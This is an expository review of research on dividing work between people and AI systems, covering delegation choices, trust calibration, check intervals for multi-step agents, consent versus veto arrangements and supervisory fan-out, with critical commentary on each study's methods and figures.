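If people divide cases badly between themselves and an AI because they lack information, giving them that information should help. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to predict whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each person's age, education, occupation and working hours. One group could also look up how income varied with these traits, a second could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each trait, a third could look up both, and a control group could look up neither.

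Each participant decided which of twelve cases to delegate and then answered all twelve, so delegating saved no work. Participants with both kinds of information did 7.2 percentage points better than the control group, or a little under one more correct case in twelve. Neither kind alone led to a significant improvement.

This fits the ideal rule, which compares the person's chance of being right with the AI's. Income statistics help the person judge the first, and the accuracy figures help with the second. Participants who saw only the accuracy figures delegated the most cases but gained little from it, even though the AI was better at the task than they were. Having both kinds of information seems to have helped people choose which cases to delegate, but it also made the task more mentally demanding than it was for the control group. Someone with a queue of patients may not have time to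 look up two sets of charts.

People who work with an AI for long enough might learn its strengths without charts. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people learn this when one assistant handles several tasks. The simulated assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten rounds of each task in varying order. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

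The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far a new observation should shift a belief. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen four earlier answers. After one more correct answer, her estimate should rise by (1 − 0.6) / (4 + 1) = 0.08, to 68%. On average, participants moved about half as far as the rule prescribed, which would take her to 64%. Some of this gap may come from measurement, because the researchers inferred how firmly people held their beliefs from hypothetical questions, and noise in the answers would make people look slower to learn than they are.

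Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate at the end of a task was ten points higher, her first estimate in the next task was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. If an assistant makes grammar mistakes, it is reasonable to be a little more wary of its travel plans. But in this experiment the carry-over was misleading, because the AI's accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in the others.

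Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they felt confident in themselves. This is close to the ideal rule, but they estimated the AI's accuracy and their own poorly. A person who has just watched an assistant do well at an easy job is likely to give it too many cases in the next job.

### When the AI delegates to people

In the first experiment of Fügener and colleagues, the AI had an advantage over the people because its confidence scores for the images were accurate on average. The mean score was 76.9%, and the AI classified 77% of images correctly. The choice of confidence threshold mattered less, since any value between 65% and 81% gave an accuracy above 84%. Only three of the 146 participants would have lowered the AI's accuracy by working with it.

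When the researchers reduced the resolution of the images, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, while people working alone got 48% right. With a threshold of 50%, delegating to people would still have raised the AI's accuracy by nine percentage points. An AI can therefore gain from delegating to people who are less accurate on average, as long as they are more accurate on the cases it delegates.

But no AI assigned work to anyone in these experiments. The participants classified all 100 images without knowing that the researchers would later discard most of their answers. Someone who gets only the images that are difficult for an AI might get tired or discouraged, or might try harder.

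Hemmer and colleagues tested this with 196 people, who each classified 20 distorted photographs. The first group got images that the AI had chosen to delegate, and these participants knew about the delegation. The second group got images from the same pool but didn't know the AI had delegated them. The third group worked alone on images drawn at random from the whole test set.

| | Told that the AI delegated | Not told | Working alone |
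| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images classified correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Task satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The first two groups barely differed, so knowing that an AI had assigned the work made little difference. The third group did better, but on different images, which the AI had picked because it predicted that people would get them right. This shows that the sorting worked. It doesn't show that anyone got better at recognising distorted photographs, although the paper describes the difference as an improvement in people's performance.

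The paper's explanation for the higher satisfaction has a similar problem. Hemmer and colleagues argue that delegation makes people more confident in their ability, which improves both their performance and satisfaction, but they measured confidence after the task. People who have just classified 20 fairly recognisable images have good reason to feel capable, and the data would look much the same if doing well had caused the confidence. This may not matter much to an employer, since people liked the work more either way. An AI that passes on only what nobody can solve would probably not have this effect.

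The team result is more informative. The AI alone classified 75.8% of the images correctly, and the AI and people together classified 80.0% correctly. The AI would have got only 60% of the delegated images right. These figures imply that it delegated about 17% of the images, so people had to classify about one image in six for a gain of four points. Team accuracy was again calculated by combining people's answers with the AI's, but this time the people were actually working on delegated images.

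### Why people accepted a robot's schedule

People may not want an AI to assign work even if it sorts cases well. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, expected people to want some say in the division of work. They had 24 people each assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. All three could fetch kits of parts, but only the humans could build. Each participant worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks; in another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest; in the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot always decided the order of the tasks.

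| Who assigned the tasks | Time to make the schedule | Time to assemble the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Participant and robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

The robot's schedules were the quickest to make and carry out. Participants said they would be more willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks than under either of the other arrangements. One found planning for three workers "a headache", but another called it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers.

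Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human in the robot's role, who pretended to plan but used the robot's algorithm. This time, willingness to work together again no longer depended significantly on who assigned the tasks. People may therefore be happier to give this authority to a machine than to a colleague. One participant in the robot experiment liked that the leader's ego could no longer influence the schedule.

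The researchers recruited these participants around a university campus. They were not factory workers and had no job or status to lose to the robot. Assigning all the tasks meant writing out a plan for 16 subtasks by hand, which took about five minutes, so some participants may have disliked the paperwork more than having the authority to assign tasks. A good planning tool might have changed their preference.

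The Lego robot only decided who did what, and the participants still did their own share of the work, whereas the agent in the triage experiment decided what happened to every patient. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with the health professionals' dislike of supervised autonomy. Some participants also suggested that the robot should assign tasks but let people override it, which is close to the case division that the professionals accepted.

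Triage also has higher stakes than the Lego task, where everyone wanted to finish quickly and a poor assignment wasted a minute or so. People disagree about what a good triage decision is, and a doctor may have to answer for a death. Some designs therefore allocate cases by moral sensitivity as well as expected accuracy.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, and the results, reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, fit this explanation. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than physical health, mental health or professional work. Those who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. People have little fulfilment to lose when an agent draws up a Lego schedule. Many respondents wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved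 or had the final say. The survey asked about imagined situations, though, and people in the middle of a task may choose differently.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Zhu and colleagues let people try several arrangements before saying which they preferred. They put 243 participants into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. As an adviser, it suggested a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. In every game, players decided each turn whether to use the AI.

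Afterwards, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI. Players who liked the adviser often mentioned keeping control.

The researchers measured each group's success as a share of the largest total gain its chips allowed. Groups without AI had reached 53.7% in an earlier study. Access to the delegate, which few people wanted, raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

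The evidence for this is weak, however. The delegate's advantage is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), and the comparison group comes from a separate study. The effect is also oddly large. In simulations where the AI played all three roles, groups reached 59.5%, only 5.8 points more than people without AI. Groups with a delegate gained more than that, even though they used the delegate for just under half of their offers. Either the players were good at choosing when to use it or the estimate is too high by chance.

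Zhu and colleagues explain the result by a "human filter", meaning that players with an adviser or coach ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. Some evidence supports this. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making them smaller than larger, and only 31% revised an offer after hearing from the coach. But accepted offers made with the adviser's help created almost as much joint value as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29). The difference was larger for offers that players made without any AI, which created 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. Filtering can't directly explain this difference, because there was no suggestion to filter.

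Better offers from the delegate may have improved the whole market, as the researchers believe. Players with a delegate may also have given it the turns they found difficult and kept those where they saw a good trade, which would make them better at choosing what to delegate than the people in Fügener and colleagues' experiments. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that assigns turns to the delegate at random.

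Time pressure may also have put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. With the adviser or coach, players then had to read the response and make their own decision in the remaining time, whereas the delegate acted for them. Players also had no information about how good the AI was, so choosing the adviser was a sensible precaution. Zhu and colleagues suggest a delegate that waits briefly before acting so that the player can veto its move, but warn that players who feel they must check every move would lose much of the benefit.

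## How the division of work changes decision speed

An agent that acts without asking saves time only if nobody has to check or undo much of its work afterwards. The health professionals in the triage experiment felt that case division was faster than advice, but an impression like this doesn't show where the time went. It helps to split the time a joint decision takes into four parts:

total time = agent time + waiting for the person + review + repair

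Agent time is how long the agent takes to produce a recommendation or carry out an action. Waiting for the person starts when the agent needs her input and ends when she turns to the case. Review is reading what the agent produced and deciding what to do about it. Repair is finding and fixing mistakes. Only some cases contain a mistake, so the average repair time per case is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the average time it takes to find and fix one.

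Suppose an agent takes 60 seconds per case, the case then waits two minutes for a person, and the person reviews it in 45 seconds. One case in ten has a mistake that takes five minutes to fix, which adds an average of 30 seconds per case. The total is 255 seconds. An agent ten times as fast would reduce it to 201 seconds, a saving of only 21%. If the faster agent also made mistakes in three cases out of ten, the total would be 261 seconds, longer than with the original agent.

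The delegation structure mostly affects the last three parts:

| Structure | Waiting for the person | Review | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Little, since she is already on the case, but she may have to wait for the agent | Every case, on top of her own decision | Mistakes she doesn't catch |
| Approval | Before every action that needs consent | Every request | Mistakes she approves |
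| Case division | Only for her own cases | None for the agent's cases, unless she looks | Her mistakes, and the agent's when someone finds them |
| Supervised autonomy | None, or a fixed time in which she can object | While the agent works, or afterwards | Possibly more, because the agent has already acted |

Under supervised autonomy, the agent doesn't wait for a person to review its work, but the person still spends time reviewing it. A mistake may also have had consequences by the time she sees it.

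Reports of very fast AI often count only the time the agent takes. In a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, software helps officers plan air operations. The Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems in the third experiment drew up plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. In the best machine results, 97% of plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. This compares the best software with ordinary human performance, but if the difference is anywhere near this large, officers would also spend less time repairing bad plans. The figures don't include the time an officer needs to choose a plan and be satisfied with it.

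Review time can grow when the software is fast. The U.S. Department of War reports that in the second experiment, two vendors' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that these were as accurate as people's. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one vendor's output. In practice she would look at only a few solutions per problem, so the person or software that picks those few makes much of the decision.

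### How many agents one person can handle

A person can save time by supervising several agents at once and attending to each only when it needs her. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably when nobody attends to it, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. Each robot therefore takes up this share of her time:

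interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

The fan-out is one divided by this share, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of a person's attention, it takes up 15 of every 105 seconds, or a seventh of that person's time, so one person can handle seven such robots.

The formula also explains why faster agents may not speed up a team. Suppose a software agent works for 90 seconds between questions, and a new version does the same work in 45 seconds. The fan-out drops from seven to four. Either way, the person is always busy and answers one question every 15 seconds, so the team gets the same amount of work done. The new version needs fewer agents running at once, but the team would get more done only if its designers made the questions quicker to answer or had each agent do more between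 them.

Olsen and Goodrich warn against simply maximising neglect time. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time increases even though it is no more capable. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for longer, but the person could spend more time writing the instructions than they save. Interaction also gets harder as robots are added, because the person has to remember what each one is doing.

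The formula assumes that the person attends to each robot as soon as it needs her. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrects it for the time a robot waits because the person is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that it has a problem.

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

If each robot in the example queues for five seconds and then waits another ten before the person notices it, the fan-out falls from seven to four (90 / 30 + 1).

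Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft that had to hit targets on a schedule, in a quiet session and a busy one. Problems that the person hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the time aircraft spent waiting for the person in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out (the number of aircraft one person can supervise) in the busy session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. They inferred inattention from a lack of activity while an aircraft had a problem, so they may have included some silent thinking.

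One version of the software was meant to save time by pointing out busy periods ahead and suggesting how to reschedule them. People who used it got absorbed in perfecting the schedule and left aircraft waiting. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence about this design. Still, it shows how advice can slow a team down by giving the person more to attend to.

### Short waits for software agents

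An agent that stops and sends a notification should cause less unnoticed waiting than those aircraft did, as long as it can tell that it needs help. But the person may have moved on to something else. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about what they do while an agent runs. The waits lasted from 15 seconds to several minutes, and people found them hard to predict. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

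Ten of the 12 people often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes worked, for example when one of them saw the agent looking in the wrong folder, but it often felt like wasted time. Eleven also reported switching to other work, and seven to their phones or social media, which could hold their attention for longer than they intended. When that happens, the agent's result sits unreviewed until the person returns, and she has to remember what she asked for before she can review it. If she comes back after ten minutes, cutting the agent's run from four minutes to two doesn't let her review the result any sooner.

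Pu and colleagues built a second chat window, next to the agent's, where people could ask questions and plan the next step without affecting the agent's work. The window also showed decisions the agent had made that the user hadn't specified. In a test with 16 people, participants spent less time away from the task when they had this window and felt they made more progress. They also reported more mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the window's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. People did some of the review while they waited, which may shorten the job but gives them less of a break.

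### How often to check a multi-step agent

Many agents carry out a long series of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil all the later ones. Frequent checks limit the damage but take time. In a simple model of this trade-off, a job has 12 steps of one minute each, every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a check takes half a minute. If a check finds an error, the agent repeats every step since the previous check.

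With a check after every k steps, a block of steps takes k + 0.5 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.95ᵏ. The agent therefore needs 1/0.95ᵏ attempts per block on average, and there are 12/k blocks:

expected time = (12 / k) × (k + 0.5) / 0.95ᵏ

For k = 3, a block succeeds 85.7% of the time and takes an average of 4.08 minutes, including repeats, so four blocks take an average of 16.3 minutes. The last column of the table adds a two-minute wait before each check to represent a person who is busy elsewhere.

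| Check after | Expected time | Person's time spent checking | Expected time if she takes two minutes to arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | 18.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 44.2 minutes |
| Every third step | 16.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 25.7 minutes |
| Every sixth step | 17.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 23.1 minutes |
| The last step only | 23.1 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 26.8 minutes |

Checking an AI agent's work every third step is fastest when the person who checks it is available immediately. If she takes two minutes to arrive, checking every sixth step is better. Checking only at the end is slow but takes the least of her time, so the best interval also depends on how urgent the job is and how busy she is.

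The model assumes that every check catches the error. If the person misses an error at an intermediate check, the agent will later return to a point that already contains it. The model also assumes that checking 12 steps takes no longer than checking one, which biases the comparison in favor of the single check at the end.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a more realistic model. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and editing an image. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if she had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". When the result was wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

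The model follows the same sequence. After each check, there are two possibilities. If everything is right, the agent continues. If not, the person inspects the steps since the last check one by one, and the agent keeps the correct steps and repeats the rest. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first mistake is at step m after the last check is

pᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − p)

If each step has a 90% chance of being correct (p = 0.9), the chance that the first mistake is at the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The model multiplies the chance for each step by the time needed to find the mistake, correct it, redo the work and finish the job. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the job, where there is always a check, to find the best place for the next check after each step.

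The algorithm can also place checks when some steps are less reliable than others. In a 16-step simulation by Zhou and colleagues, it put more checks in an error-prone stretch in the middle. When they gave all 16 steps the same success rate, it checked after nearly every step at rates of 70% or lower, and only at the end at a rate of 99%. Intermediate checks therefore save less time as agents become more reliable.

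#### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did every kind of task under both schedules, with an error planted at the same stage.

Jobs took 264.7 seconds on average with one check at the end and 228.9 seconds when checks followed the model's schedule, or 13.54% less. Each check was 38% shorter with the schedule because there were fewer steps to consider. People spent more time on checks in total, but they spent less time looking for the mistake, and the agent had less work to redo.

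Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made the job 4.5% slower, because a check at the end would have found the mistake almost as soon.

Every job in this comparison contained one error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed for each step, about a third of jobs should contain none, and extra checks would only slow those jobs down. Some real jobs would contain several errors, which would make early checks more useful. The 13.54% figure therefore applies to jobs with one error and may be too high or too low for an agent's work as a whole.

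The participants also had nothing else to do. They looked at a screen showing that the agent was working, so they were there when a check was needed. Execution by the agent took up 78% of the total time, checks 13% and looking for mistakes 9%. This breakdown includes no time for the agent waiting for someone to come back. In an office, that wait could easily cancel a saving of 36 seconds.

Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference. Many said that looking for a mistake in a long list of steps was confusing, although it took little of their time. People may therefore want intermediate checks even when these save no time. However, these participants had an unusually bad experience of the agent, because it failed in six of the seven jobs they supervised.

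### Consent or veto

When an agent needs approval, it waits until the person answers, however long that takes. A veto limits the wait, because the agent announces its next action and goes ahead unless the person objects in time. The older literature calls these arrangements management by consent and management by exception.

Suppose a person answers half of an agent's requests after ten seconds and is away for five minutes when the other half arrive. If the agent must wait for her approval, the average wait is 155 seconds. If it can act unless she objects within 30 seconds, and goes ahead early when she agrees, the average wait falls to 20 seconds, but all the time saved comes from actions that nobody reviewed.

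Early experiments did not show a consistent advantage for either arrangement. Ruff and colleagues (2002) had operators supervise up to four simulated aircraft. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that the operators performed best and understood the situation best when the automation asked for their consent. A later study by Ruff's group found no difference.

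The experiment with 12 people and four aircraft also included a veto. In one version of the software, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator stopped them during a 30-second warning. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that this version had the least waiting and did best on several measures of performance, but its aircraft destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. In the other versions, operators had to arm and fire the weapons themselves, so the experiment compared a veto with manual firing, not with consent.

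The 30-second warning caused little delay there because the attacks followed a schedule and the warning came before the planned moment. An agent that could act immediately would lose up to 30 seconds on every action. Over a long series of small, reversible steps, the waiting could take longer than letting the agent finish and fixing its mistakes. But if an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, no amount of repair time makes up for a mistake. For high-stakes actions, Zhou and colleagues suggest considering mandatory checks however reliable the agent seems.

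### Fast advice and accurate advice

Designers sometimes have to choose between an agent that answers at once and one that takes longer but is right more often. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes itself as the first work to focus explicitly on this trade-off between accuracy and time when people decide with an AI's help.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast and a slow AI in virtual reality. Seventeen people saw a dark landscape from a drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. The AI showed its classification by colouring a marker red or blue. The fast AI did so instantly and was right 78% of the time. The slow one took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

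| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's own accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People's accuracy overall, calculated from the rows above | 79% | 87% |

People did better with the slow AI than with the fast one, even though its advice left them as little as 0.9 seconds to respond. But people using the fast AI were only about one percentage point more accurate than that AI alone, and people using the slow AI were about three points less accurate than that AI alone. When the deadline is this short, having a person review every case may slow an accurate agent's decisions without improving them.

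When the fast AI was wrong, participants were right only half the time. Baker and colleagues attribute this to "blind compliance", which is too strong, because there were only two possible answers and someone who blindly followed a wrong AI would never be right. Baker and colleagues also propose that the slow AI's delay helped because people could form their own view before the advice appeared. This is plausible, but the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy. The slow AI also made few errors, about 15 per person.

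The paper is also inconsistent about workload. One passage describes the same difficult conditions throughout, while another describes blocks that alternated between low and high workload. If the workload differed between the two AIs, it could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

Baker and colleagues also combined the participants' answers to simulate teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, these teams were right 74% of the time with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. Pooling answers helps most when people make different mistakes, rather than all being misled by the same bad advice. The simulation covers more than 11 million team decisions, but they all reuse the answers of the same 17 people, who never worked together. A real team would also need time to collect everyone's answers, so it would lose some of the fast AI's speed advantage.

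## Trust and reliance under different divisions of work

Someone with two seconds to respond to an AI's advice can hardly examine it, so she has to rely on what she already thinks of the AI. Someone who hands over a case without seeing the AI's answer, however much time she has, also has to rely on a general belief, such as that the AI is good with routine patients. If she sees the answer before accepting it, she can also judge that answer by comparing it with her own or looking for a mistake.

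Checking an agent's answers improves the result only if the person can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a person checks each answer, redoes the cases she rejects, and gets half of those right. If she rejects 10 of the agent's 20 wrong answers and 4 of its 80 right ones, the total rises to 83. If she rejects the same 10 wrong answers but 16 right ones, the total falls to 77, which is worse than accepting every answer unchecked.

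### The same players with and without a preview

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of reliance in the same people. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with AI teammates. Before a game, each team picked two of 16 AI agents. The players knew these agents only by their nicknames and their play so far.

Each round began with a moderator reading a question aloud, starting with hard clues and ending with easy ones. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and shut all of its players out of the question. The players could mute an AI for the rest of the game. If they left it on, they were delegating to it, because they couldn't see its answers before they counted.

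The team that got the question right then received a three-part bonus question. For each part, the players agreed on an answer, looked at their two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The AIs acted as advisers here, and because the researchers recorded the players' first answer, they could see what the advice changed.

#### Muting an AI

The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on throughout. They achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. But they muted later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases and earlier in 18%. When they were early, it was by an average of 9.8 questions.

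Gor and colleagues treat late muting as over-reliance, which seems unfair to the players. The teams knew nothing about the AIs at first and had to see some mistakes before they could judge them, so even a sensible team would have muted later than one that knew in advance how the AIs would perform. Early muting is better evidence of misjudgement, because those teams gave up on an AI that would still have earned them points. Gor and colleagues also report that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which can't be right. If 18% of decisions were 9.8 questions early and none were late, the average would still be less than two questions early.

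A glaring mistake could make a team stop trusting an AI. One AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. A team might mute even an AI it considered knowledgeable, because such an AI can still interrupt too soon. Muted AIs continued to give advice on bonus questions, so a team could block answers it had no chance to check and still use the ones it could.

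#### Accepting or rejecting an answer

The players gained a lot from the advice:

| Who answered the bonus questions | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| Players, before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.6% |
| One of the team's AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question | 77.5% |
| Players, after seeing the AIs' answers | 81.4% |

Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance on AI was a bigger problem than over-reliance. When the players' first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, they failed to adopt it in 3.7% of cases. When their first answer was right, they gave it up for an AI's wrong answer in 1.5% of cases.

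Both rates make players' reliance on the AIs look better than it was. The 3.7% covers only teams that kept their first answer, so it leaves out teams that missed a correct AI answer because they switched from their own wrong answer to the other AI's wrong answer. This probably explains why the paper also reports that players adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which means they missed it 5.6% of the time rather than 3.7%. The over-reliance rate is an average, and players abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

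Under-reliance rose even more when one AI repeated the players' mistake and the other had the right answer. The players kept their wrong answer in 60.7% of these cases, or 57.6% according to the paper's introduction. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. They may be right, but the players and one AI also formed a two-to-one majority against the other AI. If such majorities were usually right, following them was a good policy, even though the cases counted here are ones where the majority was wrong. The paper doesn't report how often such majorities were right.

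Agreement among the AIs was otherwise a good guide. When players changed their answer because the AIs agreed with each other, they were right every time, compared with only 52.3% of the time when they relied on the confidence scores. Different people had built the AIs, so a confidence score of 93% from one could be a weaker sign of a correct answer than 87% from another.

The paper also cites overconfidence as a cause, arguing that skilled teams held on to their first answers too firmly. One strong team failed to accept many correct AI answers, a weak one accepted many wrong ones, and teams of middling skill best balanced the two errors. But there were only nine teams, and an appendix reports that highly skilled players were better than less skilled ones at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is that skill at trivia is different from skill at using an AI.

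When their two AIs disagreed, the players picked the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 87.5% of the time by the end. Each round had its own theme, so some of this improvement may come from the questions. Trivia is also a good setting for learning whom to trust, because the players know the subject and soon find out which answer was right.

### When a person helps to write the plan

An agent's plan is harder to check than a trivia answer, because a plan can look right and still fail when the agent carries it out. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent built on the language model GPT-3.5 in a simulated environment to do six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action.

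The researchers varied the person's part in each stage. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, while others had to take it as it was. During execution, some had to approve each action and could correct it, while others watched the agent work alone. This gave four groups, with the following shares of tasks completed correctly:

| | Agent executes alone | Person approves each action |
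| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's plan stays as it is | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

These differences are not statistically significant, and neither are the differences in how much the groups said they trusted the agent. People who took part in planning were less confident about the plan, and those who took part in execution were less confident about the execution. Taking part also made the work more demanding, but it didn't help people recognize which plans to doubt.

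He and colleagues measured calibrated trust by asking participants whether they trusted each of the agent's six plans to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Three of the plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all six would score 50%. All four groups scored 50% or 51%.

This measure understates calibration in one task and overstates it in another. The agent's plan for the credit card task had a flaw, but the agent still completed the task 78% of the time when it worked alone. Participants who expected a correct outcome were mostly right, yet their trust counted as miscalibrated. The plan for a trip to Japan was flawless, so trusting it counted as calibrated, even though the agent working alone usually chose an unsuitable itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time.

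#### A convincing but wrong plan

The currency task is a clearer example of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the agent's plan put both transactions into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions and failed every time. Even so, between 80% and 89% of the participants who couldn't edit this plan said they trusted it.

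Someone who compares the plan with the request will find both transactions, clearly described and in order. The problem is in how the agent turns a step into an action, which the text doesn't show. A tutorial had taught participants that the agent takes one action per step, but they had to remember this while reading a plan that seemed complete. One participant left most of the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

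The power to edit helped only a little here, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, and it may even have made some people feel safer than they should have. People who review the steps and improve the wording check that the plan says what they want, and can easily mistake this for checking that it will work. He and colleagues suggest showing, beside each step, the action the agent expects to take, so that people could spot a missing transaction before anything happens. They believe the plans' plausible look misled people, but they did not test less polished plans for comparison.

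Editing also damaged good plans. The agent's plan for changing an alarm was correct, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time when working alone but only 75% when people could edit the plan. Approving each action was more useful on the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23% because a minority of people noticed the unsuitable itinerary. Current models are far better than GPT-3.5 and should write fewer flawed plans, so editing would have less chance to help and more chance to introduce errors.

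#### Less checking over time

People may also check less the longer they work with an agent. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to repair flawed plans that divided a question among several specialised agents. Participants could edit the plan by hand, describe the changes they wanted or, in one version of the system, let the AI merge and split steps. The version with more editing tools took less effort, but its plans were slightly worse.

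As the sessions went on, participants trusted the AI's edits more and went from carefully checking intermediate results to accepting results that looked plausible. The researchers call this a "Trust-Fatigue Paradox" and attribute the decline in checking to tiredness, which is likely given that sessions lasted up to 171 minutes. But this is not much of a paradox, since people who trust an assistant more have less reason to check its work. Comparing short and long sessions with equally reliable assistants would help separate the effects of tiredness and trust.

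### When trust and delegation come apart

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) tested how closely people's trust in an AI is related to their willingness to delegate to it. The 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer attributed to an AI, rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 4, and said whether, for a similar video, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully.

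When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) But even when participants rated their trust at 3 or 4, they kept control 79% of the time, mostly by choosing to verify. They delegated fully while rating their trust at 2 or less in only three of 392 trials. High trust therefore seems nearly necessary for full delegation, but often isn't enough.

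Participants also became more willing to delegate as they went through the videos, although their trust showed no such trend. With trust held constant, each additional video multiplied the odds of choosing stronger delegation by 1.22. A participant with a 10% chance of choosing full delegation after the first of the seven videos would have about a 27% chance after the last.

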